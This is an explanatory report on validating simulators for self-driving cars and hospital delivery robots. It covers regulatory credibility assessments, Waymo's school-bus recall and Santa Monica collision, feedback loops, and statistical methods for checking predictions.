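Waymo has already changed its cars in response to how other road users treated them. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (*Wall Street Journal*), Bindley (2025) quotes a Waymo director who says that cars that drive too passively become disruptive. The company has therefore been making them "confidently assertive", which he calls necessary for expanding in a busy city like San Francisco. One pedestrian told Bindley he was caught off guard when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. He guessed correctly that the company had changed the programming.

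His surprise matters for validation because people in San Francisco had spent years learning how a very polite car behaves, and a software update made part of that knowledge wrong overnight. Suppose a developer fits simulated pedestrians to recordings of people around the polite version, then uses them to test the assertive one. The simulated pedestrians will step out as confidently as before. Real pedestrians will too at first, but will become more careful after some frights. The simulator would need to represent their behaviour both before and after they adapt.

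Delivery robots are more like the corridor robot, but researchers know less about how people adapt to them. Fieldwork for *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) compared two neighbourhoods of one city. In the business district, hurried pedestrians looking at their phones often noticed the knee-high robots only at the last moment, causing abrupt stops and near-collisions. In the other neighbourhood, families, cyclists and older people often showed curiosity or sympathy. A single rule for how people respond to the robot would be wrong in at least one of the two places. But the fieldwork compared places, so it can't show whether people in either one had changed their behaviour.

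Earlier studies also don't measure how people adapt to robots over time. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) reviews research based on surveys, online videos, street observation and experiments in controlled settings. These methods show how people react to a delivery robot on a given day. To measure adaptation, researchers would need to return to the same place over months, ideally without changing the robot's behaviour.

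### When the robot changes only the records

A prediction can also mislead its users without changing anyone's behaviour, if it determines where they look. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that sends police to areas where it predicts crime and is then updated with the crimes they discover there.

"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" models predictive policing software as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends an officer to the area of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour is added, which makes a return visit more likely. If both areas have the same crime rate, the split of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the balls in the urn at the start, so the software doesn't reliably reach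 an equal split. If one area has a crime rate of 10 per cent and the other 11 per cent, all the patrols eventually go to the second.

Ensign and colleagues then simulated two areas of Oakland, using estimates of daily drug use as the true crime rates. The busier area should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols. When the urn learned only from crimes that officers discovered, that area ended up with all the patrols. Reports from residents help, because they arrive from both areas wherever the police go. When discovered and reported crimes are weighted equally, the paper's formula gives the busier area about 60 per cent of patrols, which is much closer but still too high.

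Their correction discards each discovered crime with a probability equal to its area's share of patrols. Suppose officers make 90 visits to one area and 10 to the other, and discover a crime on a tenth of visits in both. The records contain nine crimes from the first area and one from the second. Discarding 90 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second leaves an average of 0.9 from each, so the two areas correctly look the same. In simulations, this brought both the urn and PredPol, a widely used policing program, close to the true rates, though PredPol's results remained noisy. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail if discovered or reported crimes don't reflect the true rates, and cite considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed.

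The corridor robot could create a similar loop. If it logs every person who blocks its way, and the developer chooses routes by counting these reports, the corridors it uses most will seem the worst. Dividing each corridor's count by the number of trips through it would fix that. But the policing correction assumes that patrols don't change the crime rate. It could not have corrected the prediction of 0.9 in the corridor, because the log there was accurate and people had stopped stepping aside.

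### Who bears the harm?

Feedback loops often harm people other than those who benefit from the prediction. In policing, they harm residents of the areas where patrols concentrate. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) cites work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who simulated PredPol in Oakland and found that it repeatedly sent officers to predominantly Black neighbourhoods. New arrests there would then be added to the training data and justify more patrols.

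In a hospital, an accurate average can hide differences in who can get out of the robot's way. Suppose 20 of every 100 people in the corridor push a drip stand or use a walking frame, and none of them can move aside in time. If three quarters of the other 80 step aside, the overall share is 60 per cent, exactly matching the stable prediction. The robot will keep driving at a speed that suits people who can move aside in time. Retraining won't slow it down, because the model already predicts the overall share correctly.

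Some of the harm can fall on people who never deal with the robot directly. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, including six in which the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. In a separate crash, a driver swerved round a stopped Waymo on a motorway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. A simulator that records only collisions with the robot would have missed that crash. Waymo reports far fewer injuries than human drivers cause, so these crashes don't show that caution is a mistake overall.

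A developer can also make a model more accurate by getting people to behave as it predicts. If a robot never gave way, staff would soon learn to stand against the wall, and a prediction that 95 per cent of them make way might then be correct. If each person loses three seconds and this happens 200 times a day, staff lose ten minutes a day that the robot's delivery times don't include. Soni and Fox propose something milder for vehicles that would otherwise never get through a crowd. The vehicle keeps a very small chance of not yielding, or of coming uncomfortably close, so that people don't always push in front of it. This might well work, but it imposes a risk on pedestrians who haven't agreed to it, and the slowest of them face most of that risk.

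Cars have changed pedestrians' behaviour on a much larger scale. *Jaywalking in California* (Santos, Lutzker and Griswold, 2026) traces the idea of "jaywalking" to a car-industry campaign in the early twentieth century that moved responsibility for safety from drivers to pedestrians. It also finds that crashes and police stops for jaywalking affect some groups more than others. A simulator fitted to pedestrians' behaviour after that campaign would have correctly predicted that most of them wait at the kerb, but it would not have helped anyone decide whether they should have to.

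Shaping behaviour is sometimes the whole purpose of a system. Traffic signals rely on the prediction that people will stop at a red light, and people stop largely because everyone acts on that prediction. Few people would want the signals removed. Hospitals also shape movement with one-way doors and lines on the floor, and a robot that always keeps to the left could make a corridor calmer for everyone.

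But a traffic signal differs from a robot that learns to be pushy. A public authority sets the signal's timing and publishes the rules, which bind drivers as well as pedestrians. Anyone who finds the crossing time too short can complain. It is sometimes too short for people who walk slowly, and in the fieldwork for *Is Robot Labor Labor?* it was too short for some delivery robots. When a robot's speed results from repeated retraining, perhaps nobody has decided how much time a patient with a walking frame should get to move out of the way.

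Lucas also gives a technical reason to prefer open rules. He argues that an outsider can predict people's responses only when both sides share a view of what the policy is. Policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must therefore take them "into their confidence". A hospital could announce that the robot always stops at doorways and never exceeds a fixed speed near the wards. Some staff might take advantage of this by walking in front of it, but the developer could measure how many do and expect the figure to hold for a while. If the speed changes with every retraining, staff have no fixed rule to learn, and each set of measurements describes their response to an earlier version of the robot.

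## What simulation evidence do regulators and developers accept today?

Regulators of automated cars have gone further than most in deciding when a simulated test counts as evidence. Many of their rules come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts WP.29, a forum where countries worldwide agree on vehicle standards. UNECE's guidelines include a credibility assessment, a documented review of whether a simulator is good enough to support a particular decision. UNECE's *ADS* (2024) proposed turning those guidelines into provisions for binding rules. ADS stands for automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive the car.

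### The credibility assessment, step by step

The assessment covers a manufacturer's whole toolchain: the models of the car, sensors, roads and traffic, the software that connects them, and the people who run it. The manufacturer first documents who built each model, which version produced each result, what training the staff have, and where the data came from. If engineers fitted the tyre model to measurements on dry asphalt, for example, the assessor needs to know that before accepting a simulated stop in the rain.

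The manufacturer then describes what the toolchain is for, what it assumes and where it stops being reliable. It also rates how critical each tool is, based on how badly a wrong result could hurt someone and how much the result influences the finished driving system. The most critical tools need a full assessment, the least critical need none, and the assessor decides for those in between.

Engineers then verify the toolchain, which includes estimating its numerical errors and varying the inputs to see which affect the results most. To validate it, they choose which results to compare with physical tests, such as the gap between the stopped car and a dummy pedestrian, and how closely the simulated and physical results must match. They do this for separate parts, such as the radar model, and for the whole toolchain. Finally, they estimate the remaining uncertainty from the models' inputs,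 parameters and structure.

An assessor audits all this and can compare the simulator's results with physical tests. This establishes the range of conditions in which simulated results count as evidence. Suppose a manufacturer runs 30 track tests with an adult dummy crossing a dry road in daylight, at car speeds from 20 to 50 km/h, and the simulated gaps are all within 20 centimetres of the real ones. The assessor might then accept thousands of simulated crossings in that range, but not a simulated child running out at dusk in the rain.

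Reisgys, Plaum and colleagues point out in *Validation and Plausibilization of X-in-the-Loop Tests for Driving Automation* that the proving-ground tests engineers use as a reference have uncertainties too. If a dummy starts moving a tenth of a second late, a car at 50 km/h has travelled another 1.4 metres, which could look like an error in the simulator. Engineers can reduce this problem by replaying the dummy's measured movement in the simulation instead of the planned one.

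The procedure covers physics thoroughly, but the manufacturer proposes and justifies most of the accuracy limits. It is also harder to apply to simulated people, because a dummy on a moving platform follows its programmed path whatever the car does. Even perfect agreement between the simulation and the track test is therefore no evidence of how a pedestrian would react to the car.

### The EU and UN rules

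EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets out how authorities approve fully automated vehicles, includes a version of the credibility assessment in its third annex. A manufacturer that wants simulated tests to count towards approval must show that its toolchain is credible, and an authority reviews the evidence before the vehicle goes on the market. An appendix to guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, describes how this assessment should work.

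A footnote in the regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible limit for new systems. By the rule of three from the section on real trials, showing that a system meets this limit by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, which is why manufacturers want to use simulation.

WP.29 adopted a UN regulation and a parallel global technical regulation on automated driving on 24 June 2026. The UN regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to UNECE (2026). Its final amendments number the regulation 185, still in square brackets. The regulation falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise each other's approvals. It will take effect, probably in early 2027, unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months of being notified. The global technical regulation falls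 under a separate agreement, which includes the United States. Countries that vote for it must consider putting it into national law, but it doesn't bind manufacturers directly.

Both texts rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The proposal for the global text, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), also requires a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring after release. The global rules are an advance on differing national rules, but the motoring federation FIA rightly cautioned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that they are a beginning and don't definitively validate the technology.

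In the United States, by contrast, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve vehicles in advance, as it told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution for *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet its standards, and the agency investigates if something seems wrong. A developer can therefore use a simulated test to support a release without any federal official reviewing the simulator.

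### Which claims can rest on simulation?

The strengths of each kind of test suggest which safety claims it can best support, though no simple list assigns each claim to one kind. Simulation is best for covering many variations of a known situation. If engineers try ten values each for a pedestrian's speed, her starting point, the car's speed and the lighting, they have 10,000 tests, far more than they could run on a track. In simulation, they can also rerun all of them after every software update.

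Claims about the physical car, such as how far it travels after braking on a wet surface or whether its sensors pick up a dark coat at night, need track tests at least until the simulator has matched enough track results. Road tests are necessary for claims about what the car will meet and how other people will respond to it, because engineers choose the events in a simulator and on a track. But a few months on public roads will include few emergencies, so simulation, track and road tests have to support one another.

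A simulation's omissions limit the claims it can support. Euro NCAP's *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing*, part of a scheme that rates new cars for buyers, allows manufacturers to assume perfect perception in their simulations. Such a test can show whether a car brakes in time when given a child's position, but not whether it would have detected the child.

### How much evidence does a decision need?

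In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a more general standard, V&V 40, for simulations of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration drew on it for its 2023 guidance on simulation evidence. Under the standard, a developer first states the question to be decided and exactly what role the simulator will have in answering it. The developer then rates the model risk, which combines the simulator's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence must be on 13 factors, which range from errors in the code to how closely the validation tests resemble the intended use.

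Here is how the method might apply to the corridor robot:

| Use of the simulator | Influence | Consequence of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which of ten policies to try next on an empty test course | High | Low |
| Setting a speed limit near the wards, alongside 300 trials with a padded dummy | Medium | High |
| Releasing the robot without real trials | High | High |

A roughly correct ranking is enough for the first use, where an error wastes an afternoon. The third use needs accurate collision rates, and nobody has shown that a simulator of people in corridors can provide them.

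The method is sensible, but a developer can easily understate the simulator's influence. In the second row, the influence looks moderate because the 300 dummy trials provide much of the evidence. But if none of those trials includes two people stepping out at once, the decision relies entirely on the simulator for that hazard. Developers should therefore rate influence separately for each hazard rather than once for the whole decision.

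NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, originated in the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry in 2003 after a piece of foam damaged its wing at launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers assessed the damage with a model called Crater, although the foam was far larger than anything in the tests the model was based on. Crater predicted deep damage to the heat shield, but the engineers discounted the result because they believed the model tended to overestimate damage.

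Under the standard that followed, analysts rate a simulation from 0 to 4 on several factors, including its validation, the quality of its input data and its record in earlier uses. They must also tell the decision-maker how uncertain the result is, which assumptions don't hold, and whether they have used the model outside its tested limits. V&V 40 is more useful for planning how much validation to do. But a manager may still see a single figure and never hear about the conditions attached to it, a problem that more validation can't fix and that NASA's reporting rules handle better.

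### What the rules for robots ask

Robot rules are much less specific about simulators. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, relies mainly on inspection, practical tests and measurement. For example, if a robot may touch a worker, engineers measure the force and pressure of the contact and compare them with limits for each part of the body. They can use simulation to plan the work area, but the 2025 edition has no counterpart to the UN credibility assessment. The standard also doesn't cover the corridor robot, because a hospital delivery robot isn't an industrial robot.

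The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, covers a wider range of robots. Manufacturers must assess risks, including those from behaviour they expect to change after sale. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, they must also document how they tested and validated the system. An outside body must assess any component that uses machine learning for a safety function if its behaviour can keep changing.

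The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against measures and thresholds they set beforehand. If a system keeps learning in use, its developer must also reduce the risk that biased outputs shape the data it later learns from, a rule that bears on the feedback loops in the corridor. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. How the duties affect a particular robot depends on which of those safety laws covers it. Cars mostly fall under vehicle rules instead.

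None of these three sets of rules specifies how closely a simulated corridor must match a real one. A robot developer could borrow the UN procedure or V&V 40, and a hospital could ask for either one in a contract. Otherwise, "validated in simulation" can mean anything from hundreds of paired trials to a policy that succeeded in the simulator it was trained in.

### Waymo's safety case and its simulator

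Waymo is the most informative example because it runs many driverless cars and has published a good deal about its methods. A 2023 paper by its staff explains how the company organises its safety case around hazards from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and its daily operation, but most of the supporting evidence is private.

Simulation is one of three core parts of Waymo's approach to safety, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. The company says its software has driven billions of miles in simulation. The Waymo World Model, the learned simulator from the first section, dates from February 2026 and is built on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied set of videos. Waymo argues that simulators trained only on a company's own driving are limited to what its cars have encountered.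 With this model, its engineers can type a request for an elephant, a tornado or snow on a tropical road, or turn a dashcam video into a simulated scene.

The argument for broader training data is reasonable, but Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation, as The Decoder pointed out. A simulated tornado can look realistic even if its lidar readings are wrong. To check their accuracy, Waymo could withhold recordings of unusual events from training, simulate the same events, and publish how far the simulated sensor data and the car's reactions differ from the real ones. This comparison would provide only indirect evidence about events that Waymo's cars have never recorded.

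### The collision in Santa Monica

The school collision mentioned in the previous section happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, when a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl during the morning drop-off. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of a car in a queue and ran across the road between that car and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but struck her. She reported minor injuries and didn't need to go to hospital.

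Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that one of its cars hit a person at under 6 mph, and that the company's model predicts an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so the modelled driver would have hit her with more than five times the energy. Waymo calls the model peer-reviewed, but it had published the method by 2022, in *Benchmarking AV safety*. That was before this collision, so the reviewers could not have checked how Waymo applied the model to it.

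The comparison depends on how much sooner the Waymo starts braking, which a rough calculation can estimate. Suppose both drivers start at 17 mph and brake equally hard, at 8 metres per second squared. The Waymo needs about 3.2 metres to slow to 6 mph, and the human needs about 1.2 metres to slow to 14 mph. The human must therefore have started braking about 2 metres later, which takes about a quarter of a second at 17 mph. A computer could quite plausibly react that much sooner than an attentive person.

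But the comparison also assumes that the human was driving as fast as the Waymo. If the girl had appeared at the same distance in front of a person driving at 12 mph, who reacted as slowly and braked as hard as Waymo's modelled human, the car would have stopped just before reaching her. So even if the model is right about reaction times, it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have hit her at all.

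NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for the place and time, Autonomous Vehicle International reports. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, according to NHTSA (2026). The speed limit was 25 mph, but the collision happened about 40 feet beyond a stretch with a 15 mph limit. The NTSB's preliminary report, from March 2026, gives no probable cause or impact speed and doesn't assess Waymo's comparison.

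NHTSA also asked Waymo to describe every test, analysis and simulation related to the collision and to provide the documents. That answer is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply, though the agency may have received a full account. The public has the 14 mph figure but not the assumptions about the human driver's reaction and braking that produced it.

### Did simulation miss the school-bus fault?

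US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is showing flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymos slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on before the lights had gone off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, traces this to an existing rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, and an August software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After the release, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a bus was blocking it, and moved the car.

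The behaviour appeared only when the new predictions were combined with the old rule, an error that testing each part separately can miss. Waymo spotted the first known case on the road on 22 September through fleet monitoring. Engineers identified the cause in October and sent a correction to every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo then recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles, in practice a formal report of a fault it believed it had already fixed. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

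The recall report doesn't mention simulation, so it doesn't show whether the simulator missed the fault. Perhaps nobody simulated a long enough wait beside a bus, or the simulated bus didn't trigger the faulty prediction. The simulator could also have shown the car moving off in a test that scored only collisions and so counted the run as a success. The report establishes only that Waymo's checks before release did not keep the fault off the road. The fault also may not explain every incident. Atlanta's schools had reported six since May 2025, and any that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

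The fix is harder to defend because Waymo released it after what the report calls "successful validation", yet cars continued to pass stopped buses. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports. The lack of citations is encouraging, though police don't cite every violation.

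At least one of the later incidents involved an error by a remote human assistant. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children, then sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also records that five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

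A simulator in which remote assistants always answer correctly would have shown the car waiting. To find this hazard in simulation, engineers would need to model how often assistants make mistakes, including when other drivers are ignoring the bus. If the corridor robot can ask a distant operator for help, its developer also has to validate the operator's answers, as well as the robot's movements.

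### The case for simulation, and the case against private evidence

Developers have a strong argument that they can test some dangers at scale only in simulation. They can't have children run in front of cars, and each track test with a dummy takes time to set up. Waiting for emergencies on the road would expose the public to the risk of the tests. In simulation, engineers can also repeat the same emergency with the old and new software, changing nothing else.

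Waymo used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, with its own software replacing a human driver. According to The Robot Report, the software prevented 75 per cent of the collisions, compared with 62 per cent for Waymo's model of an attentive human. No road test could have provided this comparison. But Waymo supplied the software, the reconstructions and the simulated human, so an error in any of them could unintentionally favour the company.

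Critics object more to developers' control of the evidence than to simulation itself. A developer chooses which situations to simulate, decides how closely the simulation must match reality, and benefits from a good result. In the UN system, an assessor at least reviews the toolchain, though outsiders may still see little of it. The American system leaves more to the manufacturer. In 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla whether physical tests, simulations or engineering analysis had shown that its Cybercab met each applicable federal standard. Tesla asked the agency to keep its response confidential, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. NHTSA's question concerned equipment such as brakes and mirrors, not how the car drives, but in both cases the public may be unable to see the evidence.

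Some secrecy is reasonable, because detailed tests can reveal how a product works, and developers who know the exact scenarios in an official test may tune their software to pass it. But neither reason justifies withholding how well the simulator matched physical tests or which conditions those tests covered. Waymo could publish a table of errors for its simulated pedestrians without revealing how it builds those pedestrians.

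Crash records provide a partial outside check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that, over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than human drivers' and its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that the sample is small, with only 89 Waymo crashes that police would probably have recorded. That is too few to say much about deaths or any single city, but enough to make a large overall difference hard to dismiss. Even this study relied on mileage figures that Waymo shares voluntarily and other robotaxi companies don't share.

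The study used data from 2021 to 2024, before the software release behind the school-bus recall. More recent crash data would not have revealed the fault either, since Waymo reported no collisions from it. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points out that counting collisions leaves out passing school buses and blocking emergency vehicles. A company's cars can be safer than human drivers on average even if an update makes them worse in one place where children cross the road.

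## How could a combined simulator be tested before and after a robot acts on it?

A software update or a change in people's habits can undo a simulator's validation, so the developer has to keep testing after the robot starts work. No standard procedure covers a simulator of both physics and people. For the corridor robot, a developer could assemble one mostly from methods that already work in other fields:

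| Step | What the developer does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Names the use, the place, the software versions and the largest acceptable error | Established practice |
| 2. Test each simulator alone | Compares the simulated robot with the real one, and simulated people with real people | Established for physics, but no agreed test for people |
| 3. Test them joined | Compares whole encounters between robot and person | Proposal |
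| 4. Record predictions | Writes down what the simulator expects before any real run | Established in medical trials, a proposal for robot simulators |
| 5. Run supervised trials | Runs the robot among people, with a minder ready to stop it | Established practice, except for the on-off experiments described below |
| 6. Widen use in steps | Adds busier hours and other wards, then removes the minder | Established practice |
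| 7. Revalidate | Repeats earlier steps after changes listed in advance | Widely recommended, but the methods are immature |

The order matters because a fault in the simulated brakes is cheap to fix at step 2 and could injure someone at step 5.

### Four levels of evidence

A claim such as "the simulator is accurate" is too vague to test. The developer could instead claim that version 8 of the simulator, running version 3 of the policy, predicts the daytime rate of close passes on the ground floor to within a factor of two. A close pass means the moving robot comes within 30 centimetres of a person.

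In their October 2026 survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues treat a claim as incomplete if it leaves out the operating assumptions, the software version or the way someone measured the result. They also distinguish four levels of evidence. For the corridor robot, these might be:

| Level | Question | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the simulator predict where people will be? | How often a nurse's real position falls inside the area that the simulator gave a 90 per cent probability |
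| Planning | Do the predictions lead the robot to a good path? | Room lost by taking the simulator's favourite path instead of the best one |
| Behaviour | What happens when the robot moves? | Close passes, collisions and emergency stops per 1,000 encounters |
| Operation | Does the robot stay safe over months and updates? | Time taken to notice a fault, stop the robot and restore an earlier version |

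Good results at one level don't guarantee good results at the next. Suppose the planner compares three paths past a drip stand, and the simulator predicts gaps of 50, 45 and 30 centimetres. The developer drives all three paths past a real drip stand and measures gaps of 35, 48 and 32 centimetres. The simulator's average error is less than 7 centimetres, which looks acceptable at the model level. But the robot would choose the first path, which leaves 13 centimetres less room than the second. Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of paired comparison, though they say no version of it is established yet. Such a comparison also can't reveal a safe path that the planner never considered.

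Evidence is most limited at the operational level. Most studies in the survey tested a single detector, controller switch or software release, and few followed a system through repeated updates.

### Why two valid simulators can fail together

Each simulator's output becomes the other's input, so small errors can multiply. For example, a robot and a nurse might meet head-on and keep stepping to the same side. In reality, each responds to the other's sidestep with one that is 10 per cent larger. Each simulator predicts a response the same size as the sidestep before it, an error of about 9 per cent, which is within the developer's limit of 10 per cent. In the combined simulator, a 10-centimetre sidestep therefore never grows, while in the real corridor it grows by a factor of 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 with each full exchange and reaches about 26 centimetres after five.

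Other errors come from the connection between the programs. If the physics program updates 100 times a second and the people program only 5 times, a simulated nurse may react to where the robot was a fifth of a second earlier. If she and the robot approach each other at a combined speed of 2 metres per second, they get 40 centimetres closer in that time. The developer may also have tested the simulated laser scanner only with people at least half a metre away, while the simulated visitors, like real ones, pass 20 centimetres from the robot.

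To check whether the connection between the simulators causes errors, the developer could take recorded encounters not used to build either simulator and run each one three ways. The first run gives the physics simulator the person's recorded path. The second gives the people simulator the robot's recorded path. The third runs both simulators together without recorded paths. If the typical errors in the closest distance between the robot and the person are 4, 6 and 25 centimetres, most of the error in the third run comes from the interaction between the simulators, and improving either one alone may not help much.

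The National Academies found that methods for judging accuracy are mature for some models of a single physical process, but less so for coupled systems and for models fitted to data. A corridor simulator is a coupled system, and its models of people are largely fitted to data, so step 3 is probably the least settled part of the procedure.

### Predictions on record before the first run

Before the supervised trials, the developer freezes the policy and both simulators, then records what the simulator predicts, how many encounters the trials will include and which result would count as a failure. Without this record, the developer could easily explain away a bad result, or adjust the simulator until it fits and then present the fit as a successful prediction. Wang and colleagues also recommend setting acceptance thresholds before anyone sees the final results.

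Suppose the simulator predicts 2 close passes per 1,000 encounters. At 40 deliveries a day with ten encounters each, the trials reach 1,000 encounters in two and a half days, and the observers record 8 close passes. If close passes are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2, and the probability of 8 or more is:

P(X ≥ 8) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀⁷ e⁻² 2ᵏ/k! ≈ 0.001

If the prediction were correct, a result this high would occur only about once in 1,000 attempts, so the developer should reject the prediction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about 3.5 to 16 per 1,000.

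The calculation assumes that close passes are independent. If they come in groups of four, perhaps because the same porter passes repeatedly in one afternoon, then the 8 passes form only 2 groups, compared with a predicted average of half a group. If the simulator is right, the probability of 2 or more groups is about 0.09, which is weak evidence against it. The observers should therefore record who was involved and when, as well as the count.

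Agreement between prediction and trial is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If the trials had recorded exactly 2 close passes, the confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 7 per 1,000. If the true rate were 4 per 1,000, twice the prediction, a test at the 5 per cent level would detect the error only about one time in five. With 6,000 encounters, which take 15 days, the test would detect it almost nine times in ten. A developer who claims accuracy to within a factor of two needs trials of about that length.

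### Checking every evening

The developer should check the count every evening, because it would be reckless to wait for the planned total while close passes accumulate. But each check increases the chance that a random cluster of passes will cross the threshold. With normally distributed data and ten evenly spaced checks, each at the 5 per cent level, a developer would wrongly reject a correct prediction about 19 per cent of the time.

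A sequential test allows for repeated looks. Before the trials, the developer picks a rival rate, say 6 per 1,000, and then tracks how much better it explains the results than the predicted rate of 2. After n encounters and x close passes, the ratio of the two probabilities is:

L = 3ˣ × e^(−0.004n)

Each close pass triples the ratio L, and each uneventful encounter lowers it slightly. If the prediction is correct, the probability that L ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the developer checks. The imaginary bets in SureSim rely on the same reasoning. With 8 close passes in 1,000 encounters, L is about 120, so the rejection remains valid even if the developer checked after every encounter. If the fifth pass had come at the 600th encounter, L would have reached 22, and the developer could have stopped the trials a day early.

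Robot researchers already have sequential tests for comparing two policies. Badithela and colleagues note that these tests reduce the number of real runs and remain valid no matter when the researchers stop testing.

### Switching the robot's behaviour on and off

To find out how people respond to the robot, the developer has to vary its behaviour. The developer could choose at random each hour whether the robot yields to people or holds its course, so that busy hours fall about equally under both settings. Statisticians call this a switchback experiment. A simple before-and-after comparison is unreliable because the hospital may also have become busier. Online marketplaces use switchback experiments to test prices, but using them to validate simulated people around a robot is a proposal.

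The main difficulty is carry-over, because people remember how the robot behaved an hour ago. Suppose 10 per cent of people cut in front of a robot that always holds its course. In any hour when it yields, the figure is 6 percentage points higher. If it yielded in the previous hour, the figure is another 8 points higher, whatever the robot is doing now. A robot that always yielded would therefore have 24 per cent of people cut in front of it, which is 14 points more than one that never did. The experiment can give very different answers:

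| Comparison | Robot yields | Robot holds its course | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent behaviour | 24% | 10% | +14 points |
| Random hours | 20% | 14% | +6 points |
| Strictly alternating hours | 16% | 18% | −2 points |
| Random hours, using only those that follow an hour with the same setting | 24% | 10% | +14 points |

When the settings are assigned to hours at random, half the hours under each setting follow an hour of yielding, so the carry-over raises both averages equally and cancels out. When the settings alternate every hour, all the carry-over falls in the hours when the robot holds its course, so yielding appears to reduce cutting in. The method in the last row gives the right answer but discards about half the data, and it works only if people's memory of the robot lasts no more than an hour.

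If staff remember for days, the developer has to switch weekly and discard the data from the first few days after each change. That leaves few periods to compare. If the weekly share varies by 5 points for unrelated reasons, the difference measured over ten weeks has a standard error of about 3 points, even with thousands of encounters.

If the robot switches settings often, staff who can't tell how it will behave in a given hour will learn to respond to the mix of behaviours, so the experiment may not show how they would treat a robot that always yields. A coloured light could show which setting is active, though people might then respond to the light. The developer also needs the hospital's agreement, and both settings have to meet the same safety limits.

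The simulator should predict the result of this experiment in advance. If the simulated people follow a fixed rule that ignores the robot's behaviour, the simulator will predict no difference between the settings. A clear difference in the corridor would disprove that prediction.

### Monitors and limits while the robot runs

A run-time monitor compares each prediction with what then happens. Its simplest measure is the distance between the predicted state ŝ and the observed state s:

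e = ‖ŝ − s‖

If the simulator predicted that a nurse would now be 1.2 metres away and she is 0.8 metres away, the error e is 40 centimetres. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Domberg and Schildbach in which errors of this kind revealed anomalies while a learned system was running. Wang and colleagues warn that a large error doesn't identify its cause, which could be a poor model, a faulty sensor, a change in the surroundings or an attack. A small error doesn't prove that the robot is safe, because e is also zero when the simulator correctly predicts that the robot will clip someone's heel.

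The rule for raising an alarm has to balance false alarms against delay. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second, and 1 in 1,000 ordinary predictions has an error above the alarm threshold. The robot will then raise a false alarm about every 100 seconds. Requiring three large errors in a row would remove most of these false alarms, but it would also delay real ones by a fifth of a second. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 20 centimetres in that time.

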